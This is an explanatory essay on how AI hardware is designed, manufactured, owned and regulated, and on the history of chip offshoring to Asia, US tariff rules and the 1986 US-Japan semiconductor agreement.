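# How global supply chains shaped computing hardware, its workers and the control of AI infrastructure

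## The hardware of AI and what it means to control it

AI infrastructure is the chips, memory, servers, data centres and power supply that companies use to train and run AI models. Its central component is the AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of those models. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. A large model needs thousands of accelerators working together. People in the field call this processing capacity "compute".

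Making and running Nvidia's accelerators takes many companies. Nvidia designs the chips, a Taiwanese company prints the designs on silicon, Korean and American companies supply the memory, and other firms build the servers and run the data centres. Some of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that one or very few firms or states control them and customers cannot quickly find a replacement. Who controls AI hardware therefore depends on the step and on what "control" means.

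### From design to data centre

Engineers design an accelerator by deciding what the chip has to compute, arranging billions of transistors and simulating the result before manufacturing begins. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from three suppliers: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens EDA, owned by the German group Siemens. They also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from the British firm Arm. Marciniak (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that switching suppliers is hard because a customer would have to requalify the software, the libraries of parts and the factory's specifications together.

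Nvidia is a fabless firm, meaning it designs chips and pays another company to manufacture them. Design requires highly trained people and a great deal of research money, but little physical plant. American chip companies spent $76.8 billion on research and development in 2025 (LaRocca, 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*). Design also brings in much of the industry's income. Boston Consulting Group estimated that the design of logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) accounted for 30% of the industry's value added in 2022, compared with 19% for wafer fabrication of every kind and 6% for assembly, testing and packaging. These estimates are reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on the island's chip industry.

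The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC, in Taiwan. In the foundry's factories, called fabs, machines build the chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project part of the circuit pattern onto it through a mask, and etch away the film that the coating leaves exposed. They also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. After many rounds of this, the machines add copper wiring to connect the transistors. The whole process can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

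The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints them with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines.

A fab for cutting-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). In 2018, *Trade and Labor in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (Barbe, Kim and Riker) still gave a range starting at $5 billion. Fabs also need frequent retooling. Chipmakers worldwide bought $135.1 billion of manufacturing equipment in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). TSMC accounted for about a quarter of the industry's capital spending that year. Running a fab takes skilled technicians and engineers who can tune the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work, and that know-how is at least as hard to copy as the building.

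An accelerator can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. The three major suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. They run their own fabs, so memory also requires very large fixed investments. Companies that specialise in memory spent about $58 billion on plant and equipment in 2025.

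Workers and machines test the wafer electrically to find the faulty chips, then cut it up. Advanced packaging joins the good processor chips and the HBM memory stacks into one working accelerator. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), connects them inside a single package. More tests follow before shipment.

Descriptions differ on how much skill packaging takes. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, calls it much less difficult than making the chip, and more labour-intensive. That fits ordinary chips, and it explains why so much packaging is done in countries with lower wages. Marciniak argues that for accelerators packaging is no longer a low-technology final step, because it helps determine the product's speed and power use and how many expensive parts survive assembly. The recent shortage of advanced packaging supports Marciniak's view for AI hardware. CoWoS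 capacity has been short since 2023 even though TSMC keeps adding to it, and in April 2026 the market researcher TrendForce expected only a slight easing by 2027. The shortage would probably have ended sooner if any plant with enough workers could do the job.

The next step is server assembly. Contract manufacturers, which assemble computers sold under other firms' names, mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into racks with networking, power and cooling equipment. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, all Taiwanese, are among the largest. Assembly needs workers and good logistics, but far less capital than a fab, and it adds little of the value. According to the trade outlet I-Connect007, a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Deloitte analyzed the components of a leading AI server rack and counted over 4,500 packaged chips, which made up more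 than 95% of the value of the rack's contents. Much of the assembly happens close to the customer. Carpinelli and colleagues found that American server imports in the first three quarters of 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

The supply chain ends at the data centre. Its owner is often a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, installing a rack with 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million, with two-thirds going to the rack itself and most of the rest to land, buildings, electrical systems and liquid cooling. In May 2026, TrendForce projected that nine large cloud companies would together make about $830 billion in capital investments that year. Data centres employ many people during construction but far fewer once they are running.

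### Which countries do the work

The table gives the latest comparable shares. Most come from *Taiwan at the Core*, but the memory row comes from Marciniak and the data-centre row from Carpinelli and colleagues. The shares do not all measure the same thing.

| Step | Leading places | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | United States 68%, EU 25% | Value added by company headquarters, 2022 |
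| Chip design | United States 69%, Taiwan 17%, China 12% | World market by company headquarters, 2024 |
| Chip-making machines | United States 44%, Netherlands 28%, Japan 24%, China 4% | Revenue of the ten largest suppliers, third quarter of 2025 |
| Foundry work | Taiwan 78% | World foundry market, 2024 |
| All wafer fabrication | China 24%, Taiwan 18%, Japan 17%, South Korea 17%, United States 10%, EU 8% | Installed capacity by location, 2022 |
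| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (two firms), United States (one) | Headquarters of the major suppliers, 2026 |
| Contract packaging and testing | Taiwan 54%, China 29%, United States 15% | Revenue of the ten largest firms, 2024 |
| Data centres | United States about 50% | Estimated capacity by location |

Taiwan has 78% of the foundry business but only 18% of the world's wafer capacity. These figures are compatible because capacity ignores price and includes memory and the older, cheaper chips used in cars and appliances, while foundry revenue reflects the high price of advanced processors. The foundry figure is more relevant to AI, since China's lead in total capacity does not give it a comparable position in accelerators.

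Chip companies are also often based in different countries from the factories that make and package chips. American firms earned 15% of the revenue of the largest contract packagers in 2024, yet the United States had only 3% of the world's packaging and testing capacity in 2022. The gap is wider across the whole industry. LaRocca reports that US-based companies made 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, while Miller puts the country's share of production at about 10%.

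Customs data add to the confusion because they record a product as whatever it is when it crosses the border. A chip inside a server counts as a server. A chip that Intel makes in the United States and packages in Malaysia counts as a Malaysian import when it returns, so a government that looked only at the trade figures for chips could easily mistake a packaging country for a chipmaking one. Miller estimates that in 2024 the United States bought about $50 billion of foreign chips inside other goods, on top of the $40 billion shown in its chip import figures.

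### Four kinds of control

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation "upstream" of another when it provides something that materially enables the other's work on AI. They argue that such dependencies create power, since whoever holds a scarce input can set the terms on which others get it. That is a useful start, but power over hardware takes at least four forms, and a company or government can have one without the others.

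Ownership is the plainest form of control. Whoever owns an accelerator decides what it runs and who may rent it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not capture every chip, and it measures who owns the chips rather than who uses them. Most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they train and run them on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent the chips, so they depend on the owners for access.

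Companies that can make the hardware have a different sort of control. TSMC can matter to every data centre without owning any, because Nvidia has no fab of its own. Customers of such a firm depend on its decisions about how much to build and whom to serve first. A second chip designer helps little if it uses the same foundry and packaging line, a point Marciniak makes about diversification in general.

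Governments have the legal power to permit or forbid supply. In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier American rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had enough buyers for, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). American officials could restrict sales of a chip that they neither owned nor could make, and that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan, because they had jurisdiction over Nvidia.

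Finally, workers can strike. In July 2024, members of the largest union at Samsung Electronics, one of the three major HBM suppliers, went on strike over pay. They had no claim on the finished chips and no say over export licences, but they could withhold their labour from a step that accelerator makers cannot skip.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offers a reason why a small part of the supply chain can matter so much. When an input makes up only a small share of a product's cost, a rise in its price hardly changes the total, but losing the input stops production. Akimitsu is writing about materials and components, but the argument plausibly extends to labour. A pay rise at one plant adds little to the price of a rack that costs millions, whereas a halt at that plant could delay the rack. How soon a stoppage would have an effect depends on stocks and on how much of the plant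 can run without the strikers. The argument works less well for accelerators. Chips account for nearly all of a rack's value, so their sellers can put pressure on a buyer through price as well as supply.

Google comes closer than most companies to combining these powers, but it relies on other companies to fabricate and package the chips it designs. It holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that runs on its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Although Google owns the most hardware, *Taiwan at the Core* includes it among the companies whose growth suffered because they were late in securing critical components, after Nvidia had already reserved wafers, packaging and memory in bulk.

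States are in a similar position. The United States has most of the chip designers and about half of the data centres, but it relies on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. Taiwan's foundries need Dutch and American machines, imported materials and foreign customers. Even ASML depends on outside suppliers for lasers and optics. Marciniak calls this "asymmetric interdependence", in which everyone depends on others, but not equally.

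The four powers also work at different speeds. A strike or an export ban affects the next delivery, but owners keep the accelerators already installed, so they are the safest in the short run. Their advantage fades because accelerators lose value quickly and owners have to go back to the makers for the next generation. Withholding supply hurts buyers at once, since they need a long time to approve another supplier, but it also gives them a reason to stockpile, redesign or fund a rival, so using this power can weaken it.

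How did companies and governments come to divide the production of computing hardware in this way, and how did that affect the bargaining power of workers, firms and states? The two questions are hard to separate because every time a company moved a production step to another country or handed it to a supplier, it changed the step's cost, which workers could stop it and which government could forbid it.

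## American firms move chip assembly to Asia, 1960s and 1970s

Assembly was the first stage of chipmaking that American companies moved abroad. Fairchild Semiconductor, a California firm that made transistors and some of the earliest integrated circuits, opened a plant in Hong Kong in December 1962. Over the next decade, it and its competitors set up plants in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. Moving a stage of production to another country, either within the firm or through a supplier, is called offshoring. The companies kept most of their wafer fabrication in the United States, so a chip could cross the Pacific twice before it was sold.

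### Why assembly moved first

A finished wafer holds many copies of the same component. In the early 1960s that component was usually a single transistor, an electronic switch sold in its own small package. Workers cut up the wafer, fixed each piece of silicon to a base, attached fine wires, sealed the package and tested it. Ed Pausa, who joined Fairchild in 1959 and supervised its transistor assembly line, described the work in SEMI's *Oral History Interview*. People sat in rows less than a metre apart, looking through microscopes, and lined up every chip and wire by hand. Pausa thought a worker bonded fewer than a hundred units an hour.

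Chipmakers told the US Tariff Commission that they had not automated assembly because their products became obsolete too quickly. An automated line would cost so much, they said, that they would hesitate to change the product it made, while workers could switch to a new design far more easily. Their explanation appears in the commission's 1970 report on overseas assembly, *Economic Factors Affecting the Use of Items 807.00 and 806.30*.

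Fairchild first looked for assembly workers in the United States. In the early 1960s it opened a plant in South Portland, Maine, which had about a thousand employees by the end of 1964. Pausa, who set it up, recalled that the company wanted a supply of labour, an airport, nearby universities and little union activity. Moving assembly to Asia saved much more. The Tariff Commission reported that semiconductor assemblers in Hong Kong earned 28 cents an hour in 1969, including benefits, while Americans in comparable jobs earned between $2.23 and $3.33. Accounts of Fairchild's Hong Kong plant give various wages, but the 28-cent figure has the advantage that firms reported it to a government inquiry. The figure is for 1969, and pay was probably lower when the plant opened.

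The Commission found that labour for assembling toys cost less in the Far East than in Mexico, but higher transport costs cancelled much of the difference. Chips did not have this problem because they were so small and light for their price that a company could fly them to Asia and back cheaply.

### Fairchild in Hong Kong

Fairchild got the idea of going to Hong Kong partly through Robert Noyce, one of its founders. He had personally invested in a small radio company there, and colleagues who visited it on his behalf saw the potential for Fairchild to operate there too. Fairchild was also developing a cheaper kind of transistor for radios and other consumer goods. Assemblers mounted the parts on a ceramic base, poured epoxy resin over them by hand and hardened it in an oven. This took even more labour than the older metal packages, and its buyers cared more about price than military customers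 did.

Fairchild registered its Hong Kong subsidiary on 8 October 1962, under the name Semiconductor Limited, and opened its first plant there in rented premises that December. These dates come from a memorandum to the colony's Commissioner of Labour (Fairchild Semiconductor (Hong Kong), 1969). Pausa, speaking decades later, could date the opening only to "maybe '62 or '63". The memorandum is the better source because the company wrote it within seven years of the event, for officials who could check it.

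The plant grew quickly. In January 1964 Fairchild paid HK$1.81 million at a public auction for a site in the industrial district of Kwun Tong and built a factory of about 14 floors there. There were about 1,200 workers when Pausa arrived as manager in December 1964. In the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* (2007), Pausa put the number at 5,000 by the end of 1966, and it had reached 6,000 when he left a year later.

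About 3,000 of Fairchild's 6,000 Hong Kong workers worked the day shift and 2,500 the evening shift. No more than 500 worked at night, mostly on testing. The night shift was small because Hong Kong followed an international labour rule that barred women and young people from factory work between midnight and 4 a.m., so Fairchild had to hire men for it. Women and teenagers must therefore have filled most of the day and evening jobs. Many could have worked at the large garment factory across the street instead, and Pausa told SEMI that workers would change jobs for a 5% pay rise.

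In the 1969 memorandum, Fairchild asked the Commissioner to exempt it from the ban on women's night work, which would have let it run its equipment around the clock with the workers it preferred to hire. It argued that electronics had become important to Hong Kong's exports and that the colony had to stay competitive with its neighbours. A company with plants in several countries could also use one government's concession to argue for the same from another. Singapore's labour minister had already granted waivers to two large American manufacturers. In South Korea, Fairchild's own subsidiary had permission and employed over 500 women on a shift that ran from ten at night until five to six in the morning.

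Hong Kong's workers had some bargaining power. The day shift once walked out for a week because it believed the evening shift was getting a better pay rise. Chinese-language newspapers attacked the company, and management ended the stoppage by giving the day shift a small increase. Pausa also recalled that the police had arrived within half an hour because they kept an informer in the plant.

### The spread to other Asian countries

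Fairchild opened a plant in South Korea in about 1966. Signetics and Motorola also set up there, and RCA went to Taiwan. National Semiconductor, which several Fairchild managers had joined, started in Singapore in late 1968 or early 1969, about six months before Fairchild. Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard opened plants there too. In 1971 National moved into the Malaysian state of Penang, and Intel, AMD and Siemens followed. Pausa, by then at National, remembered these years as "a new plant every year". National went on to open plants in Malacca, also in Malaysia, in about 1972, in Bangkok in 1973 and in Bandung, Indonesia, in about 1974.

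Governments competed for the factories. Most of their countries had fast-growing populations, little capital and a shortage of foreign currency, and an assembly plant that exported everything it made helped with all three. The table shows what the governments offered in about 1970, based on the Tariff Commission's account and, for Hong Kong and Malaysia, Pausa's recollections.

| Place | What it offered foreign assemblers |
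|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Free port, low taxes, plant sites; no special incentive programme |
| Singapore | Free port, plant sites, financial help, tax holiday for "pioneer" industries |
| Taiwan | Five years without income tax, then a ceiling of 18%; cheap plant sites; duty-free machinery for investments of $2.25 million or more |
| South Korea | Five years without income tax, then three at half the normal rate; duty-free machinery; guarantee against nationalisation |
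| Malaysia | Tax holidays similar to Singapore's; in Penang, an industrial zone and help with permits |

These incentives probably influenced which Asian country firms chose more than whether they went to Asia at all. Fairchild went to Hong Kong without any special programme. When it compared Taiwan with South Korea a few years later, wages in both were very low, and Pausa thought slightly higher pay, less convenient incentives or difficulties with the free-trade zones might have counted against Taiwan.

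When a ship's anchor cut the power cable to Penang, officials shut off electricity to some households for certain hours to keep the factories running.

Labour policy was part of what governments offered. Singapore had a history of strikes, mainly against the British military bases, and Pausa said that Fairchild would not have gone there in those years. Lee Kuan Yew's government then rewrote the labour regulations and restricted independent unions. Pausa recalled no stoppages at National's plant. But Chris Reardon, who ran several Fairchild plants, told the Computer History Museum panel that there was a riot at the Korean plant two or three weeks after he arrived in 1969, and that he found "union problems" in Singapore when he took over there in 1973. Fairchild settled both disputes, and its Singapore workforce grew from 1,250 to 3,500.

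Workers also bore much of the risk in a volatile industry. In a downturn, National might lay off 1,000 people from a plant of 3,000 or 4,000, then hire a similar number a year later. Some governments helped the company shorten the working week instead of laying people off.

A company with several plants could also respond to a dispute by moving work within the United States. Fairchild ran an assembly plant on the Navajo reservation at Shiprock, New Mexico. The plant's manager, Mercer Curtis, recalled that members of the American Indian Movement occupied it after a layoff of about 200 people, and that Fairchild closed it and moved production to Maine and California.

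### Paying duty only on the foreign work

American customs law made it cheaper to import the assembled chips. Importers normally paid duty on a product's full value, but items 806.30 and 807.00 of the US tariff schedule let them exclude the value of what had originally come from the United States.

Suppose a chip comes back to the United States worth $1.00, including $0.60 of American parts. At a duty of 10%, the importer would normally owe 10 cents. Under item 807.00, the duty applies only to the other $0.40, so the importer owes 4 cents.

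The example is close to the real trade in 1969, when the duty on semiconductors was 10% and American parts made up $62.4 million of the $106.2 million of semiconductors imported under item 807.00. The rate was due to fall to 6% by 1972 under the Kennedy Round, an international agreement to cut tariffs. The duty on the chip in the example would then be 2.4 cents with item 807.00 and 6 cents without it, reducing the saving to 3.6 cents.

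Both provisions originated outside electronics. Item 806.30 came from a 1956 law. Its sponsor, a congressman from Michigan, wanted to let factories around Detroit send metal to nearby Canadian plants when their own machines broke down, and he told the House that transport costs would keep such work from going to Europe. Item 807.00 grew out of a 1954 case in which the US Customs Court ruled that fitting an American engine into a Canadian motorboat had not "advanced the value" of the engine, which could therefore return free of duty. Customs officials applied the ruling to other products, and the tariff schedule of August 1963 made this practice item 807.00. In 1966 Congress dropped a requirement that firms intend, at the time they exported the parts, to bring back the assembled product.

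Under item 807.00, the American parts had to leave the country ready for assembly, and the foreign plant could do little more than put them together. A firm that sent a reel of wire for its Asian workers to cut to length lost the allowance on the wire. Item 806.30 applied to metal articles, which customs took to include uncut silicon wafers. It let the foreign plant process them further, provided that they underwent more work after returning to the United States. Final testing there could meet that condition. Chipmakers were therefore shifting some of their trade to 806.30, and in 1969 the five largest American semiconductor producers accounted for nearly all the chips imported under it.

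### The 1970 inquiry

Trade under the two tariff items nearly doubled, from $953 million in 1966 to $1,842 million in 1969. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had been asking for repeal since 1967. In August 1969 President Nixon told the Tariff Commission to investigate, and that autumn two members of Congress introduced bills to abolish item 807.00.

In December 1969 the Commission sent a questionnaire to about 1,200 firms that seemed to use the items. Those that replied accounted for 92% of imports under item 807.00. It then sent the main users a longer questionnaire about jobs, wages, productivity and costs. These replies covered only 36% of the imports under 807.00, but 88% of those by American firms that had invested in foreign assembly plants. In May 1970 the Commission held two weeks of public hearings.

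Chips were a small part of the value imported under item 807.00. Almost half was cars and other motor vehicles, mostly European, that contained a few American parts such as headlamps. But the trade was large for the semiconductor industry. Fourteen American establishments reported shipments of $513 million in 1969, and about a quarter of that was products that had come in under item 807.00.

Foreign workers earned much less than Americans but worked almost as fast. Across 30 reported cases covering radios, televisions, semiconductors and similar goods, they needed on average only 8% more hours to do the same assembly. In the Far East outside Japan, the labour cost per unit averaged 8% of the American figure, and the highest case was 11.5%. The firms that supplied these numbers had an interest in the outcome, but Pausa, who had nothing at stake by the time of the interview, also thought output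 per hour in Hong Kong was about the same as in the American plants.

Nathaniel Goldfinger, the AFL-CIO's research director, put the unions' case to the Commission, estimating that companies using item 807.00 had exported 100,000 or more American jobs in a few years. Many were low-skilled assembly jobs that the long-term unemployed could do, he argued, and the government was paying to train people for such work while giving firms a tax break to send it abroad. He said that once one company had cut its costs this way, its competitors had to follow or close. Goldfinger also objected to the idea that workers would simply adjust, because a worker with a house, seniority at the plant and children at school could not move as easily as an investor could transfer money to another country.

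The unions also distrusted the trade figures. A company that ships parts to its own subsidiary sets their price, so it can influence how much of the product counts as American. Some parts counted as American were imports that had been slightly processed in the United States.

Chipmakers replied that they were already competing with foreign producers who paid Asian wages, and would lose customers unless they did the same. A price difference of a fraction of a cent often decided a sale.

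The Commission mostly accepted the firms' view. It estimated that in 1969 about 121,000 foreign workers assembled or processed goods under the two items, while 37,000 Americans made the exported parts or finished the returned goods. It expected that if Congress repealed the items, few of the foreign jobs would come back, and the United States would probably lose more of those 37,000 jobs than it gained. The trade balance would worsen by $150 million to $200 million a year. Semiconductor firms would absorb the extra duty at first but later move more of their manufacturing abroad, although the basic materials would still come mainly from the United States.

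The figure of 121,000 counts people at work abroad, including some in Canada and Europe, rather than Americans who lost their jobs, so it does not confirm the unions' estimate. Some of the work would never have existed at American wages, because the products would have cost too much. The Commission's forecast assumed that Congress would repeal the two items and leave other imports alone. The Commission thought that production of consumer goods might return if Congress also restricted imports. The AFL-CIO saw repeal as only one step in a wider change of trade policy, but Congress kept both items.

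### Wages or the tariff?

Wages were a much stronger cause of the move than the tariff rule. In the example above, the rule saved 6 cents on a chip worth $1.00. Suppose that only 10 of the 40 cents added abroad were wages. This is a cautious assumption, because the Commission found that labour was the main part of the value added abroad. At the highest of the Far Eastern cost ratios, the same labour would have cost about 87 cents in the United States. The wage saving would be about 77 cents, nearly thirteen times the tariff saving. Freight and overheads would reduce this advantage, but they would have to be very large to bring it down to the 6 cents saved on the tariff.

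Companies also used low-wage countries to assemble chips that gained nothing from the rule. At most of the foreign plants, only about half the output entered the United States with the duty allowance. The rest went mainly to other markets or into products made elsewhere.

The dates are less conclusive about whether tariff rules drew firms abroad. Fairchild opened in Hong Kong eight months before item 807.00 took effect, but item 806.30 already existed, as did the customs practice that followed the motorboat case. That practice would probably have been hard to use for Fairchild's transistors, because an importer had to show that the American part could be removed from the finished product undamaged, and the chips were covered in hardened epoxy. Most semiconductor firms began their foreign operations in 1967 or 1968, after Congress had loosened item 807.00. The easier rules may have led some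 firms to open plants sooner, but foreign competition was also growing in those years, and the firms gave that as their main reason.

The tariff had more influence on which parts of the work stayed in the United States. The effect was clearest in clock radios. The duty on clocks was about 44%, so companies that assembled radios in Asia bought nearly all their clocks from two American manufacturers, whose products came back free of duty. Chip companies had a weaker incentive of the same kind, since they paid no duty on returning wafers made in the United States but would have paid it on wafers from an Asian fab. The exemption therefore favoured fabrication at home and assembly in Asia, which is the arrangement companies adopted. Fabrication also needed costly equipment and experienced engineers, so much of it would probably have stayed without the exemption, at least until specialist foundries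 emerged in Asia in later decades.

In 1970, the AFL-CIO was right that the government was subsidising a move that cost some Americans their jobs, even if the subsidy did not cause most of it. The firms were also right that repealing the subsidy would not bring the jobs back. In *Offshoring in the Semiconductor Industry*, Brown and Linden (2005) judged the early moves a reasonable response to competition.

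Low wages were only one reason chip assembly stayed in Asia after manufacturers began to automate it. From about 1974 they put microprocessors into bonding machines, and later added cameras that found the right spot on a chip, so workers no longer had to do this by eye. Output per worker rose steeply. National responded by concentrating production in fewer, larger Asian plants and eventually closing some of the others. Pausa said managers had found that production was not always cheapest where wages were lowest. By then Penang had many chip companies, experienced workers and a local toolmaking business that National had started, which gave firms good reasons to automate there.

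## Trade agreements spread computer production across borders, 1986 to 2015

Yoffie (1993) reports in *Foreign Direct Investment in Semiconductors* that by 1978 overseas plants were assembling and testing more than 80% of the semiconductors shipped in the United States. Because American chipmakers were importing their own products, an ordinary tariff on chips would have hurt them too. When Japanese competitors began to beat them in the early 1980s, they asked Washington for other help, and in 1986 they got an agreement with Japan that set minimum prices and a sales target. Over the next three decades, however, governments mostly freed trade in computing hardware by removing tariffs, which made it cheaper to divide production among still more countries.

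### Japanese firms take the memory market

The dispute was mainly about dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers and the kind of chip now stacked in high-bandwidth memory. One company's DRAM can usually replace another's, so buyers care mostly about price and reliability. In the 1970s and 1980s, a new generation with four times the capacity of the last appeared every three or four years, and producers had to recover their investment before the next one arrived.

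*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that American companies' share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%.

For much of the 1970s, Japanese companies caught up with each generation of American memory chips just as the next came out. Shin (2015) explains in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* that they broke this pattern by developing the 16K and 64K generations at the same time (the numbers give the capacity in thousands of bits). They also put more effort into manufacturing than into chip design. In 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers and found that the best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's.

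This strategy took a lot of money. Between 1973 and 1978, Japanese chipmakers put 17.8% of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with 12% for American chipmakers. Most of the Japanese firms belonged to large electronics groups that could pay for chip factories with money from other businesses during a slump, while specialist American chipmakers had to cut back. High interest rates and a strong dollar also made things harder for American producers in the early 1980s, according to *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020).

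The American industry also blamed Japanese trade policy. In June 1985, during another slump, the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The association complained that American companies had only a little over 10% of the Japanese market. But Japan had begun removing its quotas in 1975 and had just agreed to drop its chip tariffs. The association could not name a barrier still in force, so it based its case on market shares and Japan's past protectionism. Economists in the Reagan administration were unconvinced, partly because Japanese companies had a similar share of the American market.

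The complaints about dumping gave American negotiators more leverage. Dumping normally means selling abroad for less than at home, but American officials could also compare the export price with their own estimate of the production cost plus a profit of at least 8%. A company could therefore be found to be dumping even if it made a small profit on the sale. Micron, then a small memory maker in Idaho, filed the first case. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed another on EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off. The Commerce Department then opened a third case itself, on DRAMs of 256K and larger. In March 1986 it announced preliminary dumping margins that averaged about 40% for these DRAMs and reached 188% for EPROMs. Unless Japan settled, duties on that scale were likely to become permanent.

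Chip workers had almost no part in the campaign, and nearly all the testimony to Congress came from executives and industry officials. Irwin suggests that workers had less reason to defend a particular company because many could find similar jobs elsewhere in high technology.

### The 1986 agreement and the tariffs that enforced it

The United States and Japan reached a deal on 30 July 1986 and signed it on 2 September. Japanese exporters agreed to report their costs to the Commerce Department, which would use them to set a minimum American price for each company every quarter. Japan would also monitor the prices of chips sold in other countries. The American industry had insisted on this because, with a price floor only in the United States, American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign rivals, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese competition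 everywhere else.

The provisions on access to the Japanese market were vaguer. In the public text, Japan promised to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips. In a secret side letter, it recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly over 20% of the market within five years. American officials treated this as a commitment, but the Japanese government denied that it had made one.

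Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to make the agreement work, and the only way it knew to raise export prices was to get companies to sell fewer chips. It issued production forecasts as guidance. Although it had no legal power to order cuts, a company that ignored the guidance risked delays to its export licences. Many chips still reached other countries at low prices. Traders reportedly bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the American border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip made the trip worth more than $40,000. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki into selling DRAMs too cheaply in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to Japanese officials.

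On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in other countries and $165 million to lack of progress on market access. The tariffs covered less than 0.4% of American imports from Japan, but they led Japanese chipmakers to follow MITI's instructions. The administration lifted the tariffs imposed over dumping by November and kept the rest until 1991.

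The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Micron and Texas Instruments, the only American companies still selling DRAMs on the open market, did well, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But computer makers paid more for memory, and Irwin cites a rough calculation that computer manufacturing lost one job for every job the agreement saved in memory.

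Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the agreement's price floor hurt American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, and Japanese firms accounted for about 90% of them. It also did not apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than foreign competitors.

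The European Community challenged the U.S.-Japan chip agreement under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of prices on chip exports to other countries broke the rules. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other American computer companies formed their own lobby in 1989. When the United States and Japan renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the price floors and put the 20% figure in the public text. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, and the agreement expired in 1996.

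### Did the agreement help South Korea enter the memory business?

South Korean companies could sell memory at the higher prices without having to obey the price floors. Irwin writes that this sped up the entry of Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar, and Bown says it "arguably" did. *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996) also attributes Korea's success partly to the US-Japan agreements, along with state support and the strengths of the chaebols, Korea's family-controlled business groups.

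The timing of Samsung's growth fits this argument. Kim puts the company's share of the world memory market at almost nothing in 1984, 1.4% in 1986 and 5.6% in 1988. World prices also mattered more to Korean companies than to most, because Korea had few domestic chip buyers and exported about 90% of the chips it made in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* reported in 1992 that the agreement had helped raise memory prices and made it easier for Korean companies to profit from chips. Bown also points to Korea's share of American chip imports, which rose from about 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, but this is weaker evidence because the United States changed its customs categories between those years.

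Samsung decided to make DRAMs in 1983, three years before the agreement, and licensed the technology from Micron. Korea produced its first commercial DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984. The agreement therefore cannot explain why Korean companies entered the business, although it may have helped them survive their expensive early years.

It was also only partly responsible for the high prices. Demand for computers surged in 1988, just when MITI's production cuts had made chipmakers cautious about adding capacity. EPROMs had price floors too, but their prices did not jump in the same way. Irwin's explanation is that American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, so Japanese producers had less power over the price.

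American companies had the same chance as the Koreans but did not take it. In 1989 several of them backed a plan for a joint DRAM producer, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few firms would invest or promise to buy its chips. High prices were therefore not enough to bring in a new producer, which also needed owners who would keep spending through losses. The chaebols could do this because they had other profitable businesses.

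Samsung kept gaining after the price floors ended in 1991. It had developed the 4M and 16M generations almost simultaneously, as Japanese companies had done with the 16K and 64K, and in 1991 it became the first company to mass-produce the 16M chip. According to Shin, Samsung took two years to go from development to mass production, while its older rivals took three. Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992 and the largest memory producer in 1993, and Korea passed Japan as the leading memory-producing country in 1999.

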